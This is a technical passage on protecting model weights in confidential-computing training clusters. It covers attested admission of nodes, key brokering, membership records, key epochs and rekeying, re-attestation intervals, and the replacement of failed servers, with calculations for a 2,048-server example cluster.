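After a server passes attestation, the key broker has to send it the keys in a form that only that server can read, because the cloud operator may control the network. The broker also has to record the server in the cluster's *membership*, the list of nodes allowed to hold the keys. Nobody can take a key back, so the owner will need to know which servers had it.

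### The admission procedure

A node here means one server's confidential VM with its GPUs and NVSwitches. Existing systems supply most of the parts of an admission procedure, and the parts fit together like this:

1. The confidential VM boots and generates a new key pair. The private key stays in the VM's encrypted memory.
2. The VM contacts the broker, checks the broker's identity and receives a fresh nonce.
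3. The VM collects signed reports from its GPUs and NVSwitches. It then asks the CPU to sign a quote whose user-data field contains

 u = H(nonce ‖ public key ‖ device reports)

4. The VM sends the quote, the public key and the device reports to the broker, which passes them to the verifier.
5. The verifier appraises the evidence, compares the serial numbers with the cluster's device list, and recomputes u from the items it received. If the result differs from the signed value, someone has changed one of the items on the way.
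6. The broker adds the node to the membership and issues a credential, a short-lived certificate for the node's public key.
7. The broker encrypts the cluster's keys to that public key and sends them. Only the VM that generated the key pair can decrypt them.

The *KBS Attestation Protocol*, the specification for the key broker in Confidential Containers, covers much of this sequence. The VM sends a request, receives a challenge, returns its evidence and receives a token. It then requests each secret separately. The broker encrypts the secret with a one-time symmetric key and encrypts that key to the VM's public key. Attestation takes four messages and fetching a secret takes two, so admitting the example cluster's 2,048 servers with one secret each would take 12,288 messages, or about 205 a second if they all start within a minute.

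The specification relies on HTTPS to prove the broker's identity to the VM, but leaves out how the VM gets the public key to check the broker against. The host must not supply this key, because it could then wait until the VM holds the model's weights and answer the VM's next key request from a fake broker. The VM would encrypt its next checkpoint with a key the host has. The owner can prevent this by building the broker's public key into the VM image, where the launch measurement covers it.

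With the credential from step 6, the other nodes don't have to repeat the attestation. NVFlare is NVIDIA's open-source framework for federated learning, which trains a model across organizations without sharing their data. In its *Confidential Computing*, each participant instead collects and verifies the others' attestation tokens, and a site can refuse to join a job if a token fails the site's policy. That suits a few hospitals that don't trust one another. In the example cluster, it would take about 4.2 million token checks, all against the same owner's policy.

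### Why an unbound verdict works for any machine

If the verifier's token showed only that server 812 had passed, anyone who copied it, for example from the host's network or a log file, could present it to the broker. The broker could not tell the copy from the original and would send them the keys.

In the *KBS Attestation Protocol*, the token also contains the VM's public key, and the broker encrypts every secret to that key, so a thief who presents a stolen token can't decrypt what the broker returns. If a hostile host substitutes its own public key in step 4, u no longer matches the signed quote. The same check defeats the relay attack described earlier, in which a doctored server presents a healthy server's evidence.

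HTTPS alone doesn't solve the problem, as the specification acknowledges. An encrypted connection protects data only as far as its endpoint, which could be a proxy on the host. MarbleRun, an Edgeless Systems product for running services inside protected programs called *enclaves*, therefore ties the connection to the evidence. According to Edgeless Systems, each new service generates a key and a certificate, asks the CPU to sign a quote over the certificate's hash, and uses the same certificate to open the connection. MarbleRun's Coordinator, which admits services, checks that this certificate matches the hash in the quote, then issues a new certificate that the other services will recognize.

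### Which program gets the key

Binding ties the cluster's keys to a VM, but a VM can run many programs. Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026) point out in *ENCLAVEX* that an administrator of Kubernetes, the standard software for managing clusters of containers, can open a command line inside a confidential VM as the root user. This matters to a developer worried about its own staff, because the VM's evidence remains valid even while the administrator reads the keys.

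This design admits the VM and the application separately. A configuration service running in a protected environment first checks the reports from the VM and its GPUs. It then issues a signing key to a module in the VM's kernel and marks the VM as attested, so that a second copy cannot claim the same identity. The module hashes the running application and signs the hash. The service releases the decryption keys only after this step, and only to the application. The module also disables the kernel's memory-dump features.

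Schambach and colleagues found that this extra layer caused no measurable slowdown in inference on one H200, compared with an ordinary confidential VM, but they didn't test training. The design also relies on the VM's kernel to resist a root user who is already inside, which is a demanding requirement for Linux. It seems safer to remove the command line altogether. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* lists a workload image with no SSH, no remote command execution and no root shell. It also lists cases that the system must refuse in testing, including a modified VM image, a GPU outside confidential mode, and an attempt to open a command line.

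Keys can be released in stages. On Targon, the platform for rented servers with anonymous owners, Patidar and colleagues encrypt each VM's disk with its own random key. A small agent attests before the operating system has fully started and gets only that key. A training cluster could unlock its software the same way at boot, then release the keys to the weights after checking the GPUs.

### Who is a member, and who decides

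Several existing systems have already had to decide which machines may hold a secret, although none of them was built for training a large model:

- Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF) runs a shared database for organizations that don't fully trust one another. Each node keeps a copy inside an enclave.
- MarbleRun admits services to an application, and Constellation, also from Edgeless Systems, puts a whole Kubernetes cluster inside confidential VMs.
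- Confidential Containers contributes Trustee, the broker described above.
- Signal, the messaging app, has a recovery service that lets users restore account data with a short PIN. Its enclaves store the recovery secret and limit the number of wrong guesses.
- Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC) runs AI requests from iPhones and Macs on Apple's own servers.

| System | Who approves a join | Where the member list is | Who approves code | How a member leaves |
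|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCF | The member organizations, by vote | A ledger copied to every node | The same organizations, by vote | By vote, with a separate vote to change the key |
| MarbleRun | The Coordinator, automatically | A manifest of permitted services, not machines | Users named in the manifest | The operator stops the service |
| Constellation | Its JoinService, automatically | Kubernetes' own records | The administrator who sets the expected measurements | The administrator deletes the node |
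| Trustee | The broker's policy, automatically | No list, only current sessions | The owner, by registering reference values | The broker refuses its next request |
| Signal | Existing enclaves, if the newcomer runs the same code | The enclave group | Signal, through the measurement built into its app | The group drops it |
| PCC | Apple, then each user's device | Apple's servers, which offer devices a choice of nodes | Apple, through a public log of releases | Apple stops offering it |

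CCF keeps the most careful records. According to Microsoft's *Running a CCF Service*, a new node sends its quote to an existing one, which checks that the quote is valid and the code is approved. The new node then waits as "pending", repeating its request, and receives the secrets only after the members have voted. *Confidential Consortium Framework* (Howard, Alder and colleagues, 2023) explains that the ledger stores the proposals and votes together with the node list, signed and in plain text, so an auditor can later see who approved each machine.

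A training cluster's membership should have the same kind of record, so that an insider can't quietly add a server.

A cluster that loses a machine every few hours can't wait for a vote on each replacement. CCF doesn't require a vote during initial setup, when nodes with valid evidence and approved code join automatically. Howard and colleagues also mention that the rules can let one member who operates the service add and remove nodes alone, while other decisions still take a vote. For training, the broker could admit any server that is on the device list and passes the checks, and require two people to approve changes to the list or the policy.

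The systems also differ in how precisely they approve code. In Edgeless Systems' *Updating a manifest*, a package appears either as the exact hash of an enclave, or as a signer, a product number and a minimum security version. Microsoft's *AMD SEV-SNP* describes a similar choice for CCF, where new nodes may have to present measurements endorsed by the same issuer. Approval by signer is convenient because a new release needs no change to the list. It also means that whoever controls the signing key can put new code into the cluster without asking anyone. When the weights are valuable enough, exact hashes are worth the trouble, and for a full manifest update MarbleRun requires every user with that permission to upload the same file. (Approving firmware during a run raises further problems.)

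### Why a training run is not a consensus group

CCF and Signal's recovery service use *consensus*, in which a majority of nodes must agree on each change. A CCF service with n nodes can lose

f = ⌊(n − 1) / 2⌋

of them and keep working, so five nodes can lose two. If the example cluster were a consensus group, it could lose 1,023 servers. A synchronous training run generally stalls when it loses one.

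An untrusted server therefore sets the run back about as much as a missing one. In CCF, members can remove a suspect node and continue with the others, so they have little reason to hesitate. Training operators, however, are under pressure to leave an untrusted server in until the next checkpoint, and it keeps its keys until then.

Consensus is still useful for the broker's membership list. Five broker nodes could agree on the list, with the 2,048 training servers as non-voting clients. Without consensus, a broker replica that has no record of a server leaving may send that server the next set of keys. CCF deals with a similar problem by retiring a node in two steps. The group commits the node's removal, then commits a second change to ensure that any future leader has a record of the removal. Only then can the operator shut the node down.

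In CCF, a node that crashes can't resume from its disk, since a hostile host might have restored an old copy. It rejoins as a new node with a new identity. A training server that restarts should do the same, with a new key pair and new evidence, even if it is the same physical machine.

In PCC, a user's device encrypts its request only to nodes whose software appears in the public log, and each node handles requests by itself. The nodes don't need a common secret, so Apple can drop one without changing anything on the others. Training servers, by contrast, must share some keys because they exchange gradients and read the same checkpoints. Few developers would publish their training software, but they could keep an internal log of its hashes for auditors.

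Constellation comes closer to a training cluster. Its JoinService checks a new node's evidence and gives it a disk key and a token for joining Kubernetes, according to Edgeless Systems' *Microservices*. Edgeless Systems has since stopped active development. Eckert writes in *Our strategic shift in confidential Kubernetes* that the main reason is that all workloads in a Constellation cluster share one protected environment, so customers can't attest a single workload, and everyone with cluster access can access all of them. Being unable to attest a single workload matters little when one job fills the whole cluster, but the shared access still leaves the developer exposed to its own administrators.

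### If the broker loses its keys

The broker's keys need a backup, or a power cut could leave the owner with a checkpoint that nobody can read. According to NVIDIA's configuration template, the general release doesn't cover running Trustee with high availability or connecting it to an external key store, and both choices are left to the operator.

CCF and MarbleRun both split a recovery secret among several people. CCF uses a threshold scheme, in which any k of n shares recover the secret and fewer than k reveal nothing about it. With k = 3 and n = 5, the owner can lose two shares and still recover the secret, and two dishonest holders learn nothing. MarbleRun combines its shares with XOR, a bitwise operation, and recovery needs every share, as Edgeless Systems' *Key management and cryptographic primitives* explains. Losing one share makes recovery impossible.

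CCF can end up in the same position by accident. Microsoft's *Common Governance Operations* says the threshold defaults to the initial number of members. An owner who keeps that default needs all five people to be available after a power cut.

### One cluster key or a key for every pair

The simplest arrangement is a single *group key* that every node holds. A node can then encrypt a file once for the other 2,047 to read, as checkpoints require. CCF encrypts its ledger this way because, as Microsoft's *Node-to-Node Channels* explains, the leader would otherwise have to encrypt each entry again for every other node.

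A group key works less well for traffic between servers. Any member can decrypt any traffic it captures, including traffic between two other servers, and can forge messages from any other member because they all authenticate messages with the same key. AES-GCM, the usual encryption method, also fails badly if two messages under one key have the same initialization vector, so 2,048 senders would have to avoid ever choosing the same one. Deriving a separate sending key for each server from the group key solves this problem, but any member could still decrypt the others' traffic and forge their messages.

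With *pairwise keys*, each pair of servers agrees on its own keys. CCF uses these for messages between nodes. Each node sends the other a public value signed with its node certificate, and both compute a shared secret from the two values. They derive two 256-bit keys from the secret, one for each direction. Every message includes a counter so that the receiver can detect replays, and the nodes replace the keys periodically.

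For the example cluster, the number of pairs is

n(n − 1) / 2 = 2,048 × 2,047 / 2 = 2,096,128

which gives about 4.2 million keys in total. Each server would store 4,094 of them, or about 131 KB. CCF's handshake takes three messages, so connecting every pair would take about 6.3 million, or some 3,070 per server. These numbers are manageable, and most pairs never need to connect. In a ring all-reduce, for example, each server exchanges data with only two neighbors. The servers can agree on keys when they first communicate.

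CCF's handshake isn't ready for this scale, though. According to Microsoft's documentation, lost messages can leave the two sides deadlocked. That may be tolerable among a few database nodes, but thousands of handshakes at the start of a job will almost certainly include some lost messages, and a single deadlocked pair can hold up the run.

A developer should probably use both types of key, with pairwise keys for gradients and shared keys for stored data. Not every server needs all the shared keys, because a worker that holds one part of the model often needs only the keys to that part.

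### Key epochs

When a server leaves the cluster, it may still have the keys in memory, so the remaining servers need new ones. A *key epoch* is the period during which one set of keys is valid, and a change in membership starts the next epoch.

Adding a node is cheap. The current members can each compute the new group key from the old one,

Kₑ₊₁ = H(Kₑ)

where e is the number of the epoch, and the broker sends Kₑ₊₁ only to the newcomer. The hash can't be reversed, so the newcomer can't read earlier traffic. This protection is worth less in training than in a group chat, since the newcomer usually receives the latest checkpoint anyway.

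Removing a node takes more work because the removed node can compute the same hash. The broker has to generate Kₑ₊₁ at random and send it to everyone who remains:

1. The broker commits the removal to the membership list.
2. It encrypts the new key, with the epoch number and its own signature, to each remaining server's public key. It includes a new certificate for the new epoch in the same message.
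3. Each server confirms that it has the key.
4. The broker announces the training step at which everyone will switch. From then on, the servers reject certificates and traffic from the old epoch.

If the server has simply failed, the run has probably stalled already and can restart with the new keys. If the owner suspects theft, the run should pause before step 1, because the suspect can read any traffic encrypted with the old group key until the cluster switches to the new one.

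Existing systems don't always link removal to a change of keys. In Microsoft's CCF, members can vote to retire a node, but replacing the ledger key takes a separate proposal. All later entries then use the new key, with no restart. But every trusted node also holds the private key that identifies the service to its users. According to Howard and colleagues, the service generates that key when it first starts or recovers from a disaster. Changing the ledger key therefore doesn't help if a removed node has leaked the service's private key. This is consistent with CCF's assumption that an attested enclave is trustworthy, but a training cluster with 2,048 servers should plan for one that isn't.

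Each manifest update in MarbleRun changes the intermediate certificate that signs the services' certificates. Services that start after an update reject certificates issued before it, but services that are already running keep authenticating one another until the operator restarts them. In a training run, restarting the servers a few at a time would split the cluster into two groups that can't communicate. Contrast, the successor to Constellation, can issue new certificates without a policy change. According to Edgeless Systems' *Manifest update*, setting the current manifest again issues the certificates, but the application has to restart to use them. CCF's ledger key is the better model for training because it can change while the nodes keep running.

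A new epoch protects only data encrypted after it begins. If the removed server copied a checkpoint and its key, it can still read that copy after the owner re-encrypts the original. Re-encrypting does help if the server had the key but hadn't yet downloaded the file, as long as the owner also deletes the old version. The owner can limit the damage by encrypting each checkpoint with a separate key and sending servers only the keys they need to restart.

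### Counting the messages

After one removal, 2,047 servers need the new key. In *flat* distribution, the broker encrypts the key separately for each server and sends 2,047 messages, and each server sends back a confirmation. Assuming one millisecond per encryption and 500 bytes per message, one processor core finishes the encryption in about two seconds and the broker sends about 1 MB.

A *relay tree* reduces the number of messages the broker has to send. With a branching factor of eight, the broker sends one bundle to each of eight servers, each of them forwards parts of its bundle to eight more, and so on, and the key reaches every server in four hops. Each server's copy is still encrypted to that server's public key, and a malicious relay can delay the key but can't replace it without invalidating the broker's signature.

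A *logical key tree*, a method from research on secure multicast in the late 1990s, reduces the encryption instead. The servers are the leaves of a binary tree with 11 levels above them. Each server holds its own key and the 11 keys on its path to the root, where the root key is the group key. When a server leaves, the broker replaces the 11 keys that it knew. It encrypts each new key once for each branch below it, except at the lowest level, where only the departed server's neighbor remains:

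2 × log₂(2,048) − 1 = 21 encryptions

| Method | Encryptions by the broker | Messages the broker sends | Keys each server holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 2,047 | 2,047 | 1 |
| Relay tree, eight branches | 2,047 | 8 | 1 |
| Logical key tree | 21 | 1 broadcast, or 2,047 copies | 12 |

(The last column leaves out each server's private key.)

The logical key tree saves about two seconds of computing, which hardly matters when a restart takes minutes. It also adds 11 keys to every server, and these have to stay consistent through crashes and replacements. Without a broadcast, it doesn't reduce the number of messages. Flat distribution is good enough for 2,048 servers, perhaps with a relay tree if the broker's connection is slow.

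This holds even when failures are frequent. Meta had 419 failures in 54 days. If each had led to a removal in the example cluster, flat distribution would have taken about 860,000 messages, or 11 a minute on average.

The start of a job is the one time when the number could get out of hand. If the broker started a new epoch after every admission and sent the new key to all members each time, it would send

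1 + 2 + … + 2,048 = 2,098,176

messages before training began. It can avoid this by admitting all the servers first, fixing the membership list and then sending out the first group key once, in 2,048 messages. No server then holds the group key until the owner has a complete list of the servers that will receive it.

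## Re-checking nodes while training runs

After the broker sends out the group key, the servers may hold it for weeks or months, and a server that passed attestation on the first day can become unsafe in that time. NVIDIA might revoke a GPU's certificate, or researchers might publish a flaw in firmware that the whole cluster runs. Gu and colleagues cite a dozen papers from 2022 to 2026 on flaws in AMD's and Intel's confidential VMs, which operators have to fix with firmware and microcode updates. A device can also reset and come back in a different state. The H100 can store its confidential-mode setting in a memory chip beside the GPU, and a change to the setting takes effect only at the next reset, which could be days later.

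The verifier can repeat the check during the run, which is called *re-attestation*. Re-attestation is good at catching resets and replaced firmware but poor at catching break-ins.

### What a second report can show

Suppose that an hour into the run, an attacker exploits a bug in the program that loads training data and takes over that program in memory. The verifier then sends a new nonce, and the server returns new reports. Every value matches and the server passes, because almost all the measurements describe what the server loaded at boot.

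| Device | Fixed until a reset or reboot | Can change during the run |
|---|---|---|
| CPU, Intel TDX | Hash of the VM's startup firmware | Four runtime registers, if software adds measurements to them |
| CPU, AMD SEV-SNP | Launch measurement | Registers of a virtual TPM, if the VM has one |
| GPU, H100 | VBIOS, fuses and the firmware that the driver loads | Nothing that NVIDIA has described |
| GB200 switch tray | Running firmware and boot registers | Stored firmware copies and debug-token status, if the root of trust measures them again for each request |
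| ConnectX-8 or 9 | Firmware and most configuration | Debug-token status |

The TDX runtime registers are append-only, like a TPM's PCRs, according to *Implement Kubernetes Pod-Level Remote Attestation for Confidential Workloads on dstack* (2026).

The "driver" measurements in a GPU's report cover the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, not the driver itself. A reply in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?* explained this after a user loaded a modified NVIDIA kernel module and found that the GPU still passed attestation. A verifier therefore has to rely on the CPU's evidence to check the driver, which handles the session keys between the VM and the GPU.

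A second report can still show that the same devices are present with the same firmware. It can also show that the VM hasn't restarted, if the VM includes its admission public key in the new quote and signs the reply with the matching private key. This key exists only in the VM's memory, so a restarted VM can't produce the signature.

When a vendor publishes a flaw in firmware that a server is already running, the verdict on that server should change even though its next report will be identical to its last one. The owner can add a rule about the flaw to the policy and apply it immediately to the stored reports, without contacting any server. The verifier can also check whether a certificate has been revoked without the device's help.

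### Measuring software while it runs

To detect changes after boot, the VM has to measure its own software as it runs. *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026), a public draft from two companies and the US research organization MITRE, describes a design for this. Software in the VM hashes the kernel's table of system calls, compares the loaded kernel modules with an approved list, and watches for unexpected programs and network connections. It evaluates this evidence inside the VM and publishes only a signed result, because the raw evidence can run to gigabytes of memory.

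Much of the evidence comes from Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA), which hashes files as the system loads them and adds each hash to a log. If IMA also extends an append-only register with each hash, an attacker who loads a malicious program can't remove the entry afterward. But the attacker in the earlier example loaded no new file, so IMA would have nothing to record.

Spina and colleagues acknowledge that IMA works best for compiled programs and may miss scripts and code generated during the run. This is a serious gap for AI training, which relies heavily on Python. Their kernel checks can miss hooks that redirect a function without changing the system-call table, and an attacker who behaves like the normal workload won't trigger the behavioral checks. They also note that evidence about the GPU's behavior depends on unstandardized vendor data.

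Researchers have proposed partial remedies. *PDRIMA* (2025), a prototype for Arm's TrustZone, rehashes a program's code in memory at set intervals and blocks the program or raises an alert if the hash has changed. This would catch an attacker who rewrites the code but probably not one who changes only the data that controls it, because the prototype hashes only static parts of memory. *PS-UIE* (2026) addresses ordinary programs in confidential VMs, on the grounds that earlier work mostly protected the kernel.

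Runtime evidence also takes longer to collect. *TPM-Attest* (2026), a proposal for detecting cheating in Linux games, reports timings from a desktop computer with about 8,000 entries in its IMA log. The first attestation took 15 seconds, including 12 to read and hash the log. Repeat checks processed only new entries, so they took about three seconds, including two for the TPM's signature. A training server would have different hardware and a different log, but it should also save time by processing only new entries.

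### Intervals, events and expiring credentials

The simplest schedule repeats the check at a fixed interval. Yeluri and colleagues leave the frequency to the customer's policy, and published defaults vary widely:

- Spina and colleagues recommend 60 seconds for runtime evidence.
- NVFlare, the federated-learning framework, validates its participants' tokens every 600 seconds.
- Confidential VMs on Targon, the platform for rented servers, re-attest about every 72 minutes, according to Patidar and colleagues.

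Targon pays its hardware owners through a blockchain with a 72-minute interval, so the 72 minutes may reflect the payment schedule more than a calculation of risk.

A hostile operator can predict the next check if the schedule is fixed. The verifier can instead check at random times, as long as it limits the longest gap between checks. Spina and colleagues also recommend checks on demand, for example after a security alert. An owner could run such a check before releasing the key to a new checkpoint.

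Events should also trigger checks. The owner can't depend on the operator to report them, but some are hard to hide. A GPU reset destroys the session keys, so the job stalls. NVIDIA warns that if someone clears a GPU's ready state after attestation, the driver fails to load and the user has to reset the whole VM. Google Cloud warns that restarting the service that keeps the driver loaded can break the secure connection and require a VM reboot. The rebooted VM has to go through admission again, and Spina and colleagues likewise cancel all trust from the previous session.

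A server keeps training normally after a revocation, so the verifier has to look for revocations itself. It could do this by refreshing its certificate data every hour, even when no server is due for a check.

The third option is a credential that expires unless the server renews it by passing another check. Other servers reject an expired credential without being told to, which protects the cluster when a server stops responding or a removal message gets lost. Spina and colleagues suggest making renewal depend on the latest verdict and matching the credential's lifetime to the interval between checks. A failed check should still cancel the credential immediately.

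Expiry doesn't take away the group key, so the broker also has to start a new key epoch. The other servers have to enforce the expiry on open connections too, because a training job may keep them open for days.

The credential lifetime also determines how long the run can survive a verifier outage. If servers renew every hour and their credentials last 90 minutes, the verifier can be down for about 30 minutes before the first credential expires. After that, one server with an expired credential is enough to stall the run.

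### The longest a bad node can keep its access

In the worst case, a server goes bad immediately after passing a check. The time until it loses access is then

E = T + V + R

where T is the interval between checks, V is the time to verify the server and R is the time to give the remaining servers new keys. The table assumes 30 seconds for V, which allows for a retry, and 60 seconds for R. It also assumes, as before, that one report in 10,000 fails for a harmless reason.

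| Interval | Worst-case exposure | Reports a second | Harmless failures a day, before retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 11.5 minutes | 75 | 649 |
| 1 hour | 61.5 minutes | 12.5 | 108 |
| 24 hours | 24 hours and 1.5 minutes | 0.5 | 4.5 |

The interval between checks accounts for almost all of the exposure, so faster verification or rekeying would barely help. The verifier can handle frequent checks, since even checking all nodes every ten minutes would send it only a tenth of the 750 reports a second it has to handle at the start of the job.

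Harmless check failures would be a problem if each one removed a server, but retrying once mostly solves this. If failures are independent and checks run every ten minutes, a check and its retry would both fail about once every 15 days, which is negligible compared with a hardware failure every few hours.

The formula covers only problems the check can detect. If an attacker hijacks a program in memory without changing the evidence, the exposure lasts until the run ends. The formula can also understate the delay after a revocation. If the verifier looks up certificates only when it checks a server, and its cached data is up to an hour old, the delay can reach about two hours on an hourly schedule.

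The verifier also needs a time limit for servers that stop reporting. Spina and colleagues recommend treating a server as failed when it hasn't reported for twice the reporting interval, which would double the exposure if a hostile operator blocks the reports. A verifier that starts each check itself can set a stricter limit of a minute or two for an answer.

For the example cluster, hourly checks at random times, with extra checks after events, seem a reasonable default. The cluster could handle checks every ten minutes, but they would mainly catch firmware and configuration changes sooner, and most of those changes require a reset that interrupts the job anyway.

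### Does a check interrupt the GPUs?

Nobody seems to have published measurements of how re-attestation affects a training job. The nearest thing to guidance from NVIDIA is a 2024 forum reply in *Broken GPU state query failure in AMD + H100*, which recommends occasionally re-attesting the GPU from inside the VM and says this should work while production code is running.

The H100's design suggests that re-checking a GPU slows training only slightly. Gu and colleagues found evidence that a separate security processor produces the report, so the GPU's computing units probably don't take part. That processor also checks some of the commands that the driver sends to the GPU, so re-checking could delay those commands.

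Schambach and colleagues measured how long a check takes, but not whether it slows the workload. Attesting a TDX VM with one H200 took 1.16 seconds on average over 100 runs, from the start of the request to the verifier's response. Some of that time is spent on the CPU's report and on verification, which don't need the GPU.

Even a short pause could matter in a synchronous run if the servers took turns. Suppose each check stopped a server's GPUs for the full 1.16 seconds. Checking the 2,048 servers one after another would stall the whole run for a total of about 40 minutes per pass, while checking them all at once would stall it for 1.16 seconds. A cautious owner could have every server collect its reports at the same point between two training steps, then spread the sending and verification over the next few minutes. Before the real run, the owner should compare step times with and without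 checks, which is easy to do and may show that none of this scheduling is necessary.

### Halting the run or removing the node

Existing systems respond differently to a failed re-check. Targon moves the failed server's work to other servers, which is possible because its customers' jobs can usually run elsewhere. In NVFlare, one failed validation shuts down the entire system. One version of its code let the operator choose whether to stop the system or only the job, and stopped only the job by default.

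A synchronous run has to pause in either case, so the practical question is whether it should resume as soon as the server is gone or wait for an investigation. That depends on why the check failed. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* gives advice for each kind of error, which an owner could adapt like this:

| Failure | NVIDIA's advice | Response during a run |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout or missing reference file | Check the driver settings and network connection | Retry while training continues, within a fixed limit |
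| Wrong nonce | Attest again | Retry once, then treat it as a possible replay |
| Revoked GPU certificate | Stop using the device and replace it | Pause, remove the server and change the keys |
| Measurement mismatch | Check for developer mode and unsupported versions, and replace the system if the error persists | The same, unless a known harmless cause explains it |
| Revoked driver or VBIOS reference file | Switch to a version that NVIDIA hasn't revoked | Decide for the whole cluster, since every server with that version will fail |

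The verdict has to be detailed enough to tell these cases apart. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists token fields for a certificate's status and the reason for any revocation, so a policy can treat a certificate "on hold" differently from one that NVIDIA has permanently revoked. NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* also calls for a reason code when the key broker denies a request.

A persistent mismatch can still be harmless. NVIDIA repairs some Hopper GPUs by permanently disabling faulty memory channels, which changes the GPU's measurements. Drivers older than r550.127.05 don't recognize the change, so the repaired GPU fails attestation every time until the owner updates the driver. The repair happens during diagnostics, so the failure should appear when a GPU returns to service rather than during a run.

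If one server fails and its neighbors are healthy, the run can resume once the remaining servers and a replacement have new keys. If several servers in the same rack show unexplained mismatches, the owner should keep the run halted, because whoever altered them may have had access to the others.

The owner also has to choose a checkpoint to resume from. If the server may have been malicious, any checkpoint saved after its last successful check is suspect. With checks every 24 hours, the owner might have to discard a day of training, which would cost about $790,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. Hourly checks would reduce that loss to about $33,000.

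## Replacing failed nodes and bringing in spares

A large cluster loses far more servers to ordinary hardware faults than to failed re-checks. Every replacement gives the cluster's keys to another machine. The rest of the run usually waits while this happens, so the owner is under pressure to rush the checks.

### How often servers fail

The figure of one failure every three hours comes from Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which reports 466 interruptions in 54 days of training. Meta had planned 47 of them, for work such as firmware upgrades. The other 419 were unexpected and came every 3.1 hours on average. *TrainMover* (2024) gives 2.7 hours for the same run, probably because it counts all 466. Meta traced about 78% of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware problems, and automation handled all but three without significant manual work.

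Newer data comes from two sources. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* reports 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers in a recurring Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers a cluster of 504 B200 GPUs. Lablup was one of five companies that shared the monitoring, and it counted 17 failures in 55 days. The table scales these figures to the example cluster, assuming eight GPUs per server.

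| Source | GPUs | Failures a day per 1,000 servers | Time between failures in the example cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | Up to 16,384 | 3.8 | 3.1 hours |
| *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* | About 32,000 | 2.3 | 5.1 hours |
| The same paper's estimate | 100,000 | 6.4 | 1.8 hours |
| Lablup | 504 | 4.9 | 2.4 hours |

*SPARe* cites evidence that the time between failures is inversely proportional to the number of GPUs. By that rule, scaling up from the 32,000-GPU job gives a failure every 50 minutes at 100,000 GPUs, but Meta's estimate is every 18 minutes. The paper doesn't explain the difference. An owner of 16,384 GPUs should probably plan for a failure every two to five hours.

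Many of these failures don't require a new server. Lablup's cluster retries a job on the same servers after an application-level error, and moves it to a spare only when a GPU needs a reset or the server needs a reboot. But of the 10 GPU failures that Lablup identified by error code, 8 needed a reset or reboot. In a confidential cluster, even a server that stays in the run has to attest again after a GPU reset.

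Fewer machines go away for repair than there are interruptions. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's experience of hardware failure rates of 2 to 5% a month, with many failures requiring the vendor's help. If that percentage refers to servers, the example cluster would have 41 to 102 hardware failures a month, compared with roughly 140 to 230 interruptions.

Hopper's Protected PCIe mode also causes interruptions, because it can't replace its session keys while a confidential VM is running (NVIDIA, 2025). The owner has to shut down and relaunch the VM before the encryption runs out of initialization vectors, or data transfers will fail. The owner can schedule these relaunches, and each one goes through the same admission procedure as a replacement node.

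### The replacement, step by step

The table gives a timeline for replacing one failed server with a spare that starts powered off. It uses assumptions where nobody seems to have published a measurement.

| Step | Duration | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect the failure and find the server | 10–25 seconds | Meta's diagnostic tool |
| 2. Isolate it from the other servers | A few seconds | Assumption |
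| 3. Revoke its credential and remove it from the membership | A few seconds | Assumption |
| 4. Boot the spare's confidential VM | 5 minutes | Assumption |
| 5. Attest the spare | 1–30 seconds | 1.16 seconds measured with one GPU; 22 reports at an assumed second each |
| 6. Admit it and rekey the cluster | Up to 60 seconds | Assumption, as for re-attestation |
| 7. Load the state | About 30 seconds | Calculated from Lablup's storage speed |
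| 8. Reconnect the GPUs and resume | 17 seconds, plus a slow first step | Meta's measurements |

**Detection.** Meta's tool collects data from every GPU every 5 to 20 seconds and analyzes it in under 5 seconds. When Meta deliberately caused about 1,500 failures, the tool identified the right server in 97.8% of cases and narrowed the rest to a few candidates. Slow servers are harder to find because they may not report any error. Lablup's operators noticed them only by comparing the speed of different sessions.

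The broker should remove a failed server from the cluster even if it looks dead, because someone may only have unplugged its network cable. From outside, an unplugged server looks the same as a crashed one, but it still has the keys in memory.

When jobs restarted, Lablup measured its storage system reading at an average of 21.5% of its maximum speed, or about 150 GB a second. At that speed, a 4.9 TB checkpoint would load in about 32 seconds. That is the checkpoint size for a model with 405 billion parameters, like the largest Llama 3, assuming 12 bytes per parameter. The servers also have to decrypt the checkpoint, but each would handle only 2.4 GB if they split it equally.

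**Resuming.** The training software reconnects all the GPUs before the first step. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* measured 17 seconds for this with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000, using Meta's customized version of NCCL, NVIDIA's library for collective operations. At Meta's scale, the first training step then took up to several minutes, compared with about 20 seconds for a normal step. *FFTrainer* (2025) cites 1,000 seconds to reconnect 2,048 GPUs, so choosing good communication software may save more time than any shortcut in attestation.

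The steps can overlap. The spare can boot while the tool is still confirming which server failed, and it can download the encrypted checkpoint before it has the key. But it shouldn't receive any key until it has passed attestation and the broker has removed the old server.

The job then has to redo the work since the last checkpoint. *Leto* (2026) includes this in its definition of recovery time, which runs from the failure until the job is back where it was. *SPARe* gives a formula, from earlier work, for the checkpoint interval that keeps the largest share of time available for training:

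T_c = T_s + √(T_s² + 2·T_s·(T_f + T_r))

where T_s is the time to save a checkpoint, T_f the time between failures and T_r the restart time. With a one-minute save, 186 minutes between failures and a ten-minute restart, the best interval is 20.8 minutes, so a failure costs about ten minutes of repeated work on average. Adding five minutes to the restart only changes the interval to 21.1 minutes, so slower, attested recovery is no reason to change the checkpoint schedule.

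Recoveries often take several attempts. Lablup's automatic system retried a job about every 11 minutes. It made 73 attempts across 12 series of retries, and only four of the series ended in success. The median downtime was 1.9 hours, compared with 3.3 hours for manual recovery. If relaunching the confidential VMs added five minutes to every attempt, six attempts would take an extra half hour. Healthy servers should therefore keep their VMs and credentials between attempts and restart only the training program.

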